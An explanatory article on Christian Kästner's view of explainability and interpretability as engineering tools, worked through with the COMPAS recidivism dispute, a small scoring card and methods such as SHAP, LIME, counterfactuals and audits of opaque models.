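# Christian Kästner on explainability and interpretability as engineering tools

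## What Kästner means by an explanation, and who needs one

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The result is a model, which takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and returns a prediction. Many useful models are opaque, meaning that a person cannot follow how they get from input to prediction, either because the computation is too complex or because the owner keeps it secret. Explainability covers methods for giving people at least partial information about what such a model does.

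Christian Kästner, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who heads its doctoral programme in software engineering, treats explainability and interpretability methods as tools that an engineer picks for a particular job. His earlier research dealt mainly with software analysis and highly configurable systems. In an interview with Paderborn University, he traced his interest in machine learning to teaching. Students in his department's master's programme were going on to build products with models inside them. When no colleague took up his suggestion of a course on the subject, he and a fellow lecturer started one. He now teaches it with Claire Le Goues. Carnegie Mellon University's *Machine Learning in Production* (2026), the spring course page, describes a course for software engineers and data scientists, who have to work together on such products and often know little about each other's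 work. Kästner's accompanying textbook, *Machine Learning in Production* (2025), explains how to turn a working model into a product that a company can deploy, check and maintain.

Kästner cares about explanations because models fail. In *Planning for Mistakes*, an earlier chapter of the book, he tells designers to treat a model as an unreliable component that may get any single prediction wrong for reasons nobody foresaw. Even an obstacle detector for a driverless train that is right 99.99 percent of the time might consistently miss wheelchair users. Engineers therefore have to make the whole system safe even though the model is unreliable, for instance by putting pressure sensors in the train doors or letting a person overrule the model. Explanations can help developers find the model's mistakes, and they affect whether the person in charge overrules it when it is wrong.

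Kästner thinks engineers can use a model without fully understanding it. When asked in Paderborn how he reconciles "black boxes" with the traceability that software engineering requires, he answered that engineers should calibrate their expectations and accept components they will never fully understand but that work on average. He added that people expect much the same of others who perform a task.

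### The recidivism example

Most of the examples in Kästner's chapter *Explainability* are about predicting recidivism, or whether a person will commit another crime. American judges have wide discretion over bail, sentencing and parole, and critics have long complained that they use it inconsistently and with bias. Reformers wanted statistical evidence to replace that discretion, many jurisdictions made risk assessment mandatory, and companies began to sell tools for it. The best known is COMPAS, from Northpointe, now called equivant.

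According to Kästner, such a tool takes in demographic data, criminal history and survey responses. The COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items, some answered by the defendant and others filled in by staff from criminal records. One asks whether a parent ever went to jail or prison, and another asks how many of the defendant's friends take drugs illegally. None asks about race. The vendor, equivant, says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the items measure a person's needs, such as treatment, and that the risk assessment has "six inputs only". It was objecting to the claim, made by several researchers, that the risk score uses all 137 answers. However, a single input may combine many answers. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, found from the company's documentation that the score combines two age variables with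 several subscales, one of which, on work and education, draws on twelve questionnaire items.

What comes out is a whole number from 1 to 10. This number is a rank and not a probability. As the company explained in Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012), the software compares a person's raw score with those of a reference group, such as men in jail or women on probation, and a 10 places the person in the top tenth of that group. The company developed its general recidivism scale to predict any arrest within two years. (Kästner's chapter gives three.)

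The public controversy began in 2016 with ProPublica's *Machine Bias*. Its reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges over the next two years. COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants who did not reoffend. It had given low ratings to 47.7 percent of white reoffenders and 28.0 percent of black reoffenders. The reporters ran a statistical test meant to isolate race from criminal history, age and gender, and found black defendants still 45 percent more likely to get a higher score for future crime of any kind. Northpointe rejected the analysis. It gave ProPublica the basics of its formula but did not disclose the calculations.

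Outsiders could not settle the matter, partly because they could not see those calculations. ProPublica's test assumed that the score changes linearly with age, as the company's documentation suggests. Rudin and her colleagues at Duke University checked this by looking at the lowest raw score at each age, which should then also change linearly. In the Broward data it follows a curve, and an extra year lowers the score more for the young than for the old. Once they subtracted a curved age effect, they no longer found that COMPAS necessarily depends on race. But they admit that they, too, were guessing at a formula that only its owner could confirm.

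Their objection also leaves part of the accusation unanswered. The gap between 44.9 and 23.5 percent comes from counting and doesn't depend on any assumption about age. Whether such a gap makes a tool unfair depends on the definition of fairness, and Northpointe defended itself with a different definition from ProPublica's. Rudin and colleagues point out that the competing definitions are largely incompatible, so a tool that meets one may fail another. Publishing the formula would have ended the argument about age, but people would still have had to decide which definition to adopt.

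Kästner adds that access to a model does not guarantee understanding, since nobody can simply read through thousands or millions of parameters. COMPAS illustrates this imperfectly because much of its opacity comes from secrecy, and Rudin and colleagues describe it as the product of years of sociological research, not of modern machine learning. A large neural network would remain opaque even if its owner published every parameter.

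### Four terms

Researchers use the field's terms inconsistently, but Kästner defines how he uses them. He calls a model interpretable if a human can understand its internal workings, either all of them or at least those that matter for a given prediction. This can include working out the result by hand. His example is a recidivism scorecard, a short list of factors with points attached, which a judge could read in full.

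Explainability is a weaker requirement than interpretability. A model is explainable if some mechanism yields partial information about how it works or why it made a particular prediction. For example, an explanation might show that COMPAS relies heavily on a defendant's age but not on sex, though Kästner offers this as an illustration, not as a finding about COMPAS. An interpretable model is usually easy to explain, because anyone can read the explanation off the model itself. To explain an opaque model, an analyst may have to feed in inputs, watch the outputs and infer an explanation from them. Kästner uses the term "post-hoc explanation" only for explanations that come from such outside observation.

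A justification explains, after the fact, how a decision fits a set of rules, so that others can review the decision. Judges write justifications when they explain how a sentence follows statute and precedent. A justification need not retrace the reasoning that led to the decision, and two judges could write sound justifications for opposite decisions on the same facts.

Transparency means disclosing information to users or the public in terms that non-experts can follow. In the recidivism case, the judge might have to disclose that they used a risk tool, and the company might publish its data sources and fairness audit results. Kästner notes that people in policy debates prefer this word to the more technical ones.

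Kästner's teaching draws these distinctions slightly differently. In the lecture slides *Explainability and Interpretability* (2024), by Kästner and Le Goues, an explanation is the "justification of a single prediction", which merges two things that the book keeps apart and leaves out explanations of a model as a whole. Transparency in the slides means that the user is aware of the model or of how it works, so it depends on what the user knows, not on what the company has disclosed. The slides also give two common definitions of interpretability from the literature, both of which make it a matter of degree. One is how well a human can understand the cause of a decision. The other is how consistently a human can predict the model's result, which has the practical advantage that one can measure it by showing people inputs and asking what the model will return.

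The book separates explanation from justification, which seems the more useful choice for an engineer. A story can justify a high risk score but have nothing to do with how the score was computed, in which case it wouldn't help a developer find a fault.

### What an explanation leaves out

Kästner acknowledges that an explanation may convey little. A prediction can depend on hundreds of factors that interact and matter only past certain thresholds, and it may be impossible to separate their effects. Explanations therefore usually include only the few most influential factors, which makes them partial by design.

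A single prediction can also have several partial explanations. Suppose a model rates a defendant as high risk. It may be true both that one fewer prior arrest would have changed the rating and that being fifteen years older with the same record would have changed it. These explanations convey different things, and someone has to choose which one the defendant or the judge will see.

Even a complete account of the computation would show only how the model used its inputs, not why it is right to use them that way. Kästner's example is a model in which risk changes at the ages of 24 and 40. Anyone can state those boundaries, but explaining why they lie there might require understanding the learning algorithm and the data behind it. An explanation that covered all of this could itself become incomprehensible, even to experts.

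He then asks whether people do any better. A judge who assesses risk without a tool could name some of the information used, but probably not how much weight each piece carried. Kästner writes that the judge would instead offer "a carefully curated narrative that supports their decision". ProPublica reported a similar case. Judge James Babler of Wisconsin saw the COMPAS scores of a man who had stolen a lawnmower, threw out a plea deal for a year in county jail, and imposed two years in state prison. At a later hearing, Babler reduced the sentence to eighteen months and said he would probably have given that sentence without COMPAS. His statement is unusually exact about how much a score affected a human decision, but no one can check it.

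The comparison is a good argument against the view that an explanation is worthless unless it is exact and complete, but it gives less support to the idea that partial explanations are good enough for a courtroom. A higher court can review a judge's written reasons and overturn them, whereas a risk score gets no such review unless somebody sets one up. A model is also a fixed calculation that its owner could open to inspection, unlike a judge's mind. Kästner holds that approximate explanations may be unacceptable for sentencing and bail, where he prefers models that people can fully understand.

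### Five purposes

If no single explanation is complete, an explanation's value depends on what someone wants to do with it. Kästner and Le Goues suggest to their students that interpretability may matter little for a hobby project or for a well-studied problem such as reading printed characters. For cases where it does matter, *Explainability* distinguishes five purposes.

Debugging is the most common use of explanations in practice, according to a 2020 interview study by Umang Bhatt and colleagues that Kästner cites. Developers need the explanation to show them why the model did badly on some input and what to change. They might discover, for example, that a recidivism model's predictions depend on the height of the accused, which would suggest that the model has learned a chance pattern in its training data. Developers work with explanation tools interactively and can use technical output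 that would be useless to almost anyone else.

Auditors instead ask whether the model is acceptable at all. They must be able to establish whether it relies on race or sex, or on a proxy for either, and whether it is safe and secure, including whether people can manipulate it. For example, an auditor should know if a defendant can lower the score by giving different answers to questions about anger management. An explanation that is good enough for a developer, who can test a hunch and discard it, may not be enough for an auditor, who has to reach a conclusion others can rely on.

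Kästner's third purpose is collaboration between people and models, along with human oversight of automated decisions. Here the explanation is for the person who acts on the prediction, such as a judge with a risk score or a loan officer reviewing an application that the system rejected. This person must decide, case by case, when to accept the output and when to override it. Northpointe itself tells agencies to expect staff to depart from the recommended risk level in 8 to 15 percent of cases. To override a score sensibly, staff have to know what drives it. Mark Boessenecker, a California judge who trains other judges in using such evidence, gave ProPublica two examples. A man who had molested a child every day for a year might still come out as low risk, "because he probably has a job", while a drunk man might look high risk because he is homeless. A judge who knows this can discount the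 score when it isn't relevant to the decision.

Kästner notes that many judges distrust the tools and ignore the scores, so good predictions go unused. But an explanation that matches a judge's intuitions may also encourage unwarranted trust in the model. He therefore wants explanations to expose faulty reasoning as well as reassure, and to suit the reader's needs and technical ability.

People affected by a decision need an explanation to preserve their dignity and to appeal. Kästner argues that an inscrutable automated decision can reduce a person to a data point, and that an understandable explanation can restore some sense of control. A defendant should be able to notice that the system used the wrong age and contest the result. A prisoner who learns that vocational training improves the chance of parole can sign up for it. These people have little use for technical detail. In the later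 chapter *Transparency and Accountability*, Kästner reports study after study in which end users did not want it.

They do, however, know facts that others in the process may not. COMPAS rated James Rivelli, a Florida man, 3 out of 10. He told ProPublica he was surprised the rating was so low, because he had spent five years in a Massachusetts state prison. He guessed that Broward County did not count out-of-state sentences, though it is supposed to. Rivelli could question the rating because he knew his own record, but a defendant has no reason to appeal an error that works in his favour.

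The last audience is scientists, who may want an explanation because the model has found a pattern they have not. They must be able to turn the pattern into a hypothesis and test it. Kästner mentions research on smell, where opaque models can help build a "robot nose" even though science still has no good account of how animals smell things. Testing matters because models learn correlations. Elsewhere in the book, he notes that several studies of patient data linked male baldness to symptomatic COVID infection, though age plausibly explains both. A model trained on such records could predict well from baldness, and an accurate explanation of the model would include baldness as an important factor.

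## Explaining a model to the developers who debug it

In one exercise in *Explainability and Interpretability*, Kästner and Le Goues ask students to debug a graduate admissions system that seems to rank applicants from historically black colleges low. A developer could ask whether the model relies on the applicant's college in general, why it ranked one applicant low, or which past records led it to do so. Kästner's chapter *Explainability* groups explanation techniques the same way, into those that explain a model, a single prediction or the training data.

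Most of the techniques need only a model's inputs and predictions. A developer usually has much more, including the training data and the means to retrain the model, and can use these to test what an explanation suggests.

### A scorecard small enough to check

It is easiest to see where an explanation goes wrong on a model that anyone can work through by hand. Kästner uses a recidivism scorecard that comes from Cynthia Rudin and Berk Ustun's *Optimized Scoring Systems* (2018):

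| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +2 |
| Five or more prior arrests | +2 |
| A prior arrest for a misdemeanour | +1 |
| No prior arrests | −1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

If the total is more than 1, the card predicts that police will arrest the person again within three years of release. In symbols, it predicts arrest when

$$\sum_j \lambda_j x_j > \lambda_0$$

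where $x_j$ is 1 if condition $j$ holds and 0 if it does not, $\lambda_j$ is the number of points for that condition, and $\lambda_0$ is the threshold, here 1.

An algorithm called SLIM chose both the conditions and the points. *Optimized Scoring Systems* gives the card, and *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015) describes the method. The data cover prisoners released in 1994. Police arrested 59 percent of them again within three years. SLIM looks for whole-number points between −10 and 10 that produce as few errors as possible, using at most eight conditions. The researchers based that limit on a 1956 paper about how many items a person can handle at once.

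The card is easy to read but often wrong. In testing, Rudin and Ustun found that it flagged 76.6 percent of the people police later arrested and 44.5 percent of those police did not arrest.

Two hypothetical people, neither with a misdemeanour arrest, illustrate the scoring. A 22-year-old with six prior arrests gets 4 points and a prediction of arrest. A 30-year-old with two prior arrests gets 0 points and a prediction of no arrest. These calculations are not published results.

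### What the model relies on overall

A developer can read a small model directly. Kästner counts scorecards, linear models with few terms, and shallow decision trees as inherently interpretable. But the type of model does not guarantee interpretability. His slides include a linear formula with six-figure coefficients and long products of variables, which hardly anyone could follow.

For an opaque model, one option is to train a simple model to imitate it. The developer collects a set of inputs, records the opaque model's prediction for each, and trains something like a shallow decision tree to reproduce those predictions. This is a global surrogate. The usual measure of how well it fits is

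$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (s_i - m_i)^2}{\sum_i (m_i - \bar{m})^2}$$

where $m_i$ is the opaque model's prediction for input $i$, $s_i$ is the surrogate's prediction, and $\bar{m}$ is the mean of the opaque model's predictions. A perfect copy scores 1, while a surrogate that always guesses the mean scores 0. The formula leaves out what actually happened to anyone, so a high value shows that the surrogate agrees with the model but not that either is right.

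Even close agreement does not prove that the two models work the same way. Kästner warns that a surrogate for COMPAS might use sex even if COMPAS does not, if sex correlates with something else in the data. A surrogate may also fit well on average but badly for some group of people. In the notes to his slides, Kästner faults ProPublica for drawing conclusions about which features COMPAS relies on from a linear model of its scores. He also asks why anyone who can build a highly accurate surrogate is not using an interpretable model in the first place. A surrogate is an easy way to get hunches for debugging, though an audit may require more.

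Permutation feature importance needs no second model. The developer measures the model's error on labelled data, shuffles one column so that, for example, each person receives somebody else's age, and measures the error again. Lecture slides from the University of Munich, LMU's *Permutation Feature Importance (PFI)*, define the importance of a feature as the average increase in error over $m$ shuffles:

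$$\text{PFI} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left(E(\tilde{D}_k) - E(D)\right)$$

Here $E(D)$ is the error on the original data and $E(\tilde{D}_k)$ is the error after the $k$-th shuffle. In Kästner's hypothetical example of a recidivism model, shuffling people's sex barely increases the error, shuffling their age increases it more, and shuffling their number of prior arrests increases it much more.

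Shuffling can create records of people who could not exist. If a developer shuffled only the "no prior arrests" column of the scorecard's data, some records would show both no prior arrests and five or more. A developer can learn little from errors on such records about how the model treats real people. The result also varies from shuffle to shuffle and combines a feature's own effect with its interactions with other features.

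Developers can calculate this importance on the training data or on validation data, which the model has not seen. According to the slides, there is a case for each. Comparing the two may help with debugging. If a feature matters only on the training data, the model has probably memorised a chance pattern.

An importance score is a single number, so it does not show whether risk rises or falls with age. A partial dependence plot does. The developer sets everyone's age to 18, averages the model's predictions, repeats this for 19, 20 and so on, and plots the averages. For a model $f$ and an age $a$, the height of the curve is

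$$\text{PD}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(a, c_i)$$

where $c_i$ stands for everything about person $i$ except age. For the two people above, count a prediction of arrest as 1 and no arrest as 0. At any age from 18 to 24 the card predicts arrest for both, so the average is 1. From 25 to 39 it predicts arrest only for the one with six prior arrests, and the average is 0.5. From 40 onwards it is 0. The plot therefore drops twice, at 25 and at 40, although the prediction for each person changes only once. A developer can see this by drawing a separate curve for each person, known as an individual conditional expectation plot.

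Christoph Molnar, whose book on interpretable machine learning Kästner recommends, describes a more extreme case in *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*. If a feature raises the prediction for half the data and lowers it for the other half, the average can be a flat line, and the feature seems to have no effect. Like shuffling, the method can also produce unrealistic cases, such as a person two metres tall who weighs less than 50 kilograms. Molnar also warns against overinterpreting regions with little data. In his model of bicycle rentals, the predicted number stops falling when the wind rises from 25 to 35 kilometres an hour, probably because the data included few such days. He adds that a partial dependence plot shows a causal relationship within the model but not necessarily in the real world. Knowing the relationship within the model is often enough for debugging.

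Developers can also plan for explanation when they design the model. Kästner's slides describe concept bottleneck models as partially interpretable. In these models, an opaque part predicts features that people can recognise, and a simple model then uses those features to make the final prediction. A developer can check whether a mistake arose in the features or in the simple model. However, somebody has to label those features in the training data.

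### Why the model made one prediction

A developer who is looking into one odd prediction may get little from averages over a whole data set. LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses a surrogate model that only has to be accurate near the input in question. The software generates many other inputs, obtains the model's prediction for each, and fits a linear model $g$ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

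$$\sum_z w(z)\left(f(z) - g(z)\right)^2$$

The weight $w(z)$ is larger for inputs $z$ that are more like the original. The coefficients of $g$ indicate how much each feature influenced the prediction. For text or images, the software changes words or parts of the picture and highlights those that affected the prediction. Developers use this to catch shortcuts, such as a model that identifies an animal from the field behind it.

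LIME's explanation depends on how quickly the weights shrink with distance. The scorecard predicts arrest for the 22-year-old with six arrests, and for anyone within two years of that age with five to seven arrests. If LIME counted only these close neighbours, every coefficient would be zero and neither age nor arrests would seem to matter, but both would seem to matter if it also counted more distant people. Kästner notes that LIME's results are often unstable because it fits its linear model to sampled points. He adds in his slides that many different mechanisms inside a model can produce the same heat map, so a developer who sees a highlighted region still has to work out how the model used it.

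SHAP also measures the influence of each feature, and Kästner reports that it has largely replaced LIME because it is more stable. It applies an idea that Shapley developed in 1953 for cooperative games. According to *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko brought the idea to machine learning in 2010, and it spread widely after a 2017 paper by Lundberg and Lee.

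Start with stand-in values for all of a person's features, and replace them one at a time with the real values. Each replacement may change the prediction. Because the size of the change can depend on the order of the replacements, the Shapley value of a feature is its average effect over every possible order. LMU's *Shapley Values for Local Explanations* gives a formula that, in slightly simpler notation, is

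$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{p!}\sum_{\tau}\left(v(S_\tau \cup \{j\}) - v(S_\tau)\right)$$

Here $p$ is the number of features and $\tau$ runs over their $p!$ possible orders. $S_\tau$ is the set of features given their real values before feature $j$ in order $\tau$, and $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the features in $S$ have their real values. Ten features have 3,628,800 possible orders, so software usually approximates the result.

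A Shapley explanation of the prediction for the 22-year-old uses the 30-year-old's values as stand-ins. If the age changes first, the score rises from 0 to 2 and the prediction switches to arrest. Changing the number of arrests next adds two more points but doesn't change the prediction. If the number of arrests changes first, it switches the prediction, and age then has no effect. Each feature therefore accounts for the whole change in one order and none of it in the other, so both have a Shapley value of 0.5.

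The card would still predict arrest if the 22-year-old had two prior arrests instead of six, or if he were 30 and still had six. He therefore didn't need to be both 22 and have six prior arrests for the card to predict arrest.

The result also depends on the stand-in values:

| Reference person | Shapley value of age | Shapley value of prior arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, two prior arrests | 0.5 | 0.5 |
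| Aged 30, no prior arrests | 0 | 1 |
| Aged 45, two prior arrests | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, the card takes off a point for having no prior arrests, so changing the age to 22 brings the score only to 1, which is not enough to switch the prediction. Only the change in arrests can do that. In the third row, the card takes off a point for being over 40, so only the change in age can switch the prediction. The card, the person and the method are the same in every row, and all six numbers are correct. LMU's slides compare the prediction with the average prediction over a data set, which avoids relying on a single reference person. But the developer still has to choose the data set, and should know which one the software used before interpreting the chart.

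An anchor is a short condition that always, or almost always, fixes the prediction, whatever the other features are. In Kästner's example, the scorecard always predicts arrest for anyone under 40 with five or more prior arrests. The 22-year-old also fits another anchor, being aged 18 to 24 with at least one prior arrest. A developer who sees only the first anchor might think that being as young as 22 hardly matters, and one who sees only the second might think the same of having as many as six arrests. Anyone can check on the scorecard that both anchors hold without exception. With an opaque model, software has to find anchors by trying many inputs, so the anchors it finds may have a few exceptions.

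Counterfactual explanations describe a change that would have reversed the prediction. If the 22-year-old were 40, he would have 1 point, and the card would predict no arrest. The same is true if he had no prior arrests. If he were instead 25 with four prior arrests, he would have 0 points. Kästner says developers typically look for the smallest change or a change to the fewest features, and here these two aims conflict. Making him 40 changes only one feature, but by eighteen years, while making him 25 with four prior arrests changes two features by only three years and two arrests.

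Software finds counterfactuals by searching for a nearby input with a different prediction, which is also how attackers look for inputs that fool a model. The search can miss the best counterfactual or find none within the permitted distance. It may also suggest changes that nobody could make, although this matters less to a developer than to a loan applicant.

A developer should choose among these correct explanations based on the suspected fault. If they think the age in a record is wrong, a counterfactual can show whether correcting it would change the result. If they want to know whether the prediction would stay the same despite small errors in all the features, an anchor is more useful. The developer risks stopping at the first explanation that confirms their hunch.

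Some models can be explained by example. A nearest-neighbour model bases its prediction on the most similar cases in its training data, so a developer can look at those cases. This helps only if the model's measure of similarity makes sense to people. Researchers have extended the idea to image classifiers that compare parts of a photograph.

### Which training data caused it

A fault may come from the data, which a developer can inspect through prototypes and criticisms. Prototypes are typical examples in the data, and criticisms are examples that the prototypes represent poorly. The developer can find both by grouping similar records, and may discover that a criticism is mislabeled or belongs to a kind of person the data barely covers. However, the developer has to decide in advance how many to look for, and the grouping uses all the features, including those the model ignores.

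An influential instance is a training example whose removal noticeably changes the model. Kästner imagines a single 85-year-old whom police keep arresting, and whose record alone shapes how a model treats old age. The direct way to find such a record is to retrain the model without each example in turn and compare each result with the original. Rudin and Ustun needed 20 minutes to fit a related scorecard to 22,530 records, so doing this for every record would take about 313 days on one machine. Faster methods exist for some kinds of model, such as logistic regression.

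Removing single examples can also miss a fault that several of them share. If a clerk entered the same wrong age in fifty records, leaving out one might change almost nothing. As an alternative, Kästner mentions setting aside a small set of trusted data and looking for other training examples that push the model towards wrong predictions on it. Developers can also divide the test data into groups to find where the model performs worst, which may be a good first step because it shows where an explanation is needed.

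### How developers use the tools

Kästner's claim that debugging is the main use rests on a 2020 study, and more recent evidence is limited. *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability* (2026) reports interviews with 14 practitioners from 11 companies. It found that practitioners often use SHAP and LIME to understand how models work, but typically turn to tailored approaches for particular stakeholders' needs. The interviews suggested that explainability matters for transparency, improving models and reducing bias.

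These findings fit Kästner's view that developers use general-purpose tools that would not suit everyone else. But 14 interviews could not establish that debugging is still the main use, and interviews cannot show whether developers find faults sooner with a SHAP chart than without one.

Interviewees often mentioned the lack of standardised approaches and communicating with non-technical people as difficulties. The scorecard example suggests that standards would help even among developers, because two developers using SHAP to explain the same prediction could choose different reference people and so attribute the prediction to different features.

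Most of these techniques are easiest to apply to a table with named columns, but many developers now work with language models. Kästner and Le Goues have revised their course to emphasize AI agents more, and its spring 2026 edition covers language models throughout. The lecture on explainability is still paired with the same book chapter, and the required reading is "Black Boxes are not Required", a podcast interview with Rudin. Students then complete a lab on explanation tools and an assignment on explainability. The schedule lists no lecture specifically on explaining language models.

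The 2024 slides treat generative models as a bonus topic. They mention LLM Attributor, a tool that links generated text to training data, which extends the search for influential examples to language models. They also raise the possibility of explanations in ordinary language, which a developer can read without learning to interpret a chart. But if a model writes these explanations, they are more output from the system under investigation and may not match what it computed.

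## Auditing a model and choosing one for high-stakes decisions

An auditor can check every prediction the recidivism scorecard could make. The card distinguishes three age bands, three ranges of prior arrests, and whether any of those arrests was for a misdemeanour. That makes fifteen possible combinations, excluding the impossible ones, and the card predicts arrest for seven of them. Listing all fifteen shows that the card flags a 20-year-old with one prior arrest but not a 45-year-old with twenty, as long as none of the arrests was for a misdemeanour. An auditor might well ask the card's owner to justify this difference.

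Kästner uses the card as his example of a model that is easy to audit. In *Explainability*, he writes that anyone can see it uses neither race nor any obvious correlate of race. It also ignores the severity of the crime, which judges are supposed to assess for themselves. It uses age, so people can debate whether it should.

Kästner is too generous about the correlates of race. Five or more prior arrests add as many points as being young does, and criminal history often correlates with race. In the Florida data behind the COMPAS dispute, black defendants had an average of 4.4 past crimes and white defendants 2.6, according to *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017). An auditor can read a model to learn what it uses and how much each item counts. The auditor also needs records of what people later did to find out whether the model is wrong more often about one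 group than another.

### Auditing COMPAS from outside

Many auditors cannot inspect the model itself. Kästner notes that outside audits of proprietary models often rely on a surrogate model instead. He and Le Goues warn in *Explainability and Interpretability* that this is "likely not sufficient" for showing compliance, and the dispute over COMPAS illustrates why.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that ProPublica's statistical model of COMPAS scores did not explain COMPAS itself. Age and criminal history correlate with race in all her data sets, so a surrogate could imitate a recidivism model well by using race even if the original never did.

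Missing data makes this worse. Rudin and colleagues point out that the public data include none of the questionnaire items about work, education and substance abuse that feed into the general risk score. If people's answers vary with age, a surrogate, however flexible, will attribute some of the effect of those answers to age. The Duke researchers' check of the lowest score at each age avoids this problem, but only if age alone contributed to those scores.

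An outside audit can still establish a lot. The objections above apply to ProPublica's statistical model of the scores, not to its count of errors, and *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists* found the same racial gap in that count. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) is therefore too sweeping when it dismisses ProPublica's findings as "not validated".

An auditor who can submit invented cases can change one answer and see whether the score changes, which shows directly whether the model uses that answer in that case. ProPublica couldn't do this because it had only the scores of real defendants.

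### Kästner's three warnings

Near the end of his chapter, Kästner warns that post-hoc explanations are approximations that may be wrong and may give people only an illusion of understanding. He therefore writes that they "may not be acceptable" for sentencing and bail decisions, though he still teaches post-hoc tools for debugging.

He also warns of overreliance. People are less likely to override a wrong prediction if it comes with an explanation. Kästner says several experiments have shown this, and that it happens even when the explanation is faithful. Switching to a scorecard therefore doesn't remove the risk.

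The evidence is more mixed than his chapter suggests. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, review experiments on both sides. In a 2024 experiment by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays with help from an opaque model. They were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the model. The heat maps made experts more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) also found that explanations reduced overreliance in some cases. But Vered and colleagues (2023) found that explanations did not reduce people's bias towards the machine and sometimes increased it. In a 2019 experiment by Eiband and colleagues, explanations with no content produced about as much reported trust as real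 ones.

The difference may arise because some explanations are easier to check than others. A radiologist can look at the highlighted patch and decide whether it shows a lesion, but a judge who learns that six prior arrests raised a score cannot check in the same way whether the defendant will offend again. If so, an explanation helps most when it directs people to evidence they can judge for themselves.

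Engineers can also change how a system presents its output. Hatherley and colleagues mention making users wait 30 seconds, or record their own judgement, before the system gives its recommendation. An engineer should test such a design with the people who will use it, and include cases where the model is wrong. A survey of users' trust in the system would not reveal overreliance.

Kästner also warns that a dishonest company could choose whichever partial explanation suits it, and that readers may not recognise what it leaves out. He offers no data on how often this happens, but the scorecard example shows how it could. The Shapley value of the 22-year-old's age ranged from 0 to 1 depending on the reference person. A vendor that wanted to hide its model's reliance on age could pick a reference person who makes the value 0, without reporting any false numbers. If the vendor published the model,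 anyone could calculate the other values.

### Rudin's argument

Kästner's preference for interpretable models in court is close to Rudin's, but Rudin takes a stronger position. She wants people to stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. Kästner's slides list her five premises under the heading "Hypotheses".

Her opening premise is that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict, at least for structured data with meaningful features. Her main example comes from CORELS, an algorithm that learns short lists of rules. From the Florida data it produced this model:

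1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i + \lambda K$$

where $e_i$ is 1 if the list is wrong about person $i$ and 0 if it is right, $K$ is the number of rules before the final "otherwise", and $\lambda$ is the price of a rule. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.005, so an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least half a percentage point. The algorithm can prove that no other list built from the same conditions does better, and on the Florida data this took less than a minute.

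*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists* compares such lists with COMPAS on 6,907 people, in ten rounds that each tested a list on people it had not learned from. The lists were right 66.5 percent of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0 percent, counting a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of a new charge. This difference is smaller than the usual variation of almost two points between rounds. The comparison slightly favours CORELS because it learned from Broward County records, whereas COMPAS had produced its scores before anyone knew the outcomes. Still, it is remarkable that a few rules about age, sex and past crimes match a tool with a 137-item questionnaire. Neither is very accurate, however, since 46 percent of these people faced new charges and predicting no new charges for anyone would have been right 54 percent of the time.

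CORELS also leaves the argument about fairness unsettled. None of the best lists used race when the researchers let the algorithm include it, yet lists without race still wrongly flagged black defendants much more often than white ones. The rules above also predict arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no record, but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record. Interpretability makes this easy to see and challenge, but someone still has to decide whether it is acceptable.

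Rudin's next premise is that explanations of opaque models are unfaithful. She argues that if an explanation matched the model everywhere, nobody would need the original. Rao (2025) proves a formal version of this in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measuring the complexity of a model $f$ by $K(f)$, the length of the shortest program that computes it. Any explanation $g$ with $K(g) < K(f)$ must differ from $f$ on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$, which contradicts the definition of $K(f)$.

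The theorem doesn't show how often they differ, or whether the differences matter. Rao also shows that an explanation of a small region can be much simpler than the model and still accurate there. Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" fits surrogates, but it is too strong for some other methods. For example, if a counterfactual explanation is that the model would reverse its prediction if a man were ten years older, anyone with access to the model can check by running it with the changed age. Rudin instead objects to counterfactuals because the smallest change may not be the same for everyone, and because it leaves out circumstances that the data do not record.

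She also argues that explanations often leave out too much to be useful. In her example, heat maps for a photograph of a dog look almost the same whether they explain the label "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute".

Another premise is that a judge who can read the whole model will know what information it lacks and can allow for it, whereas one who sees only a score may count a factor twice or not at all. COMPAS, for example, does not use the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

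Finally, she argues that complicated systems make human error more likely. If staff have a 1 percent chance of entering each of 130 answers wrongly, more than half of all questionnaires will contain a mistake. If mistakes are independent, the share is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73 percent. But according to the documentation that Rudin and colleagues used, the general risk score depends on only 26 questionnaire items and two ages, so about 25 percent of scores would use at least one wrong input. That is still far too many for bail decisions, though the 1 percent rate is only an assumption.

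Rudin acknowledges that COMPAS would apparently be interpretable if the company published it, so it is weaker evidence about models too complex for anyone to follow.

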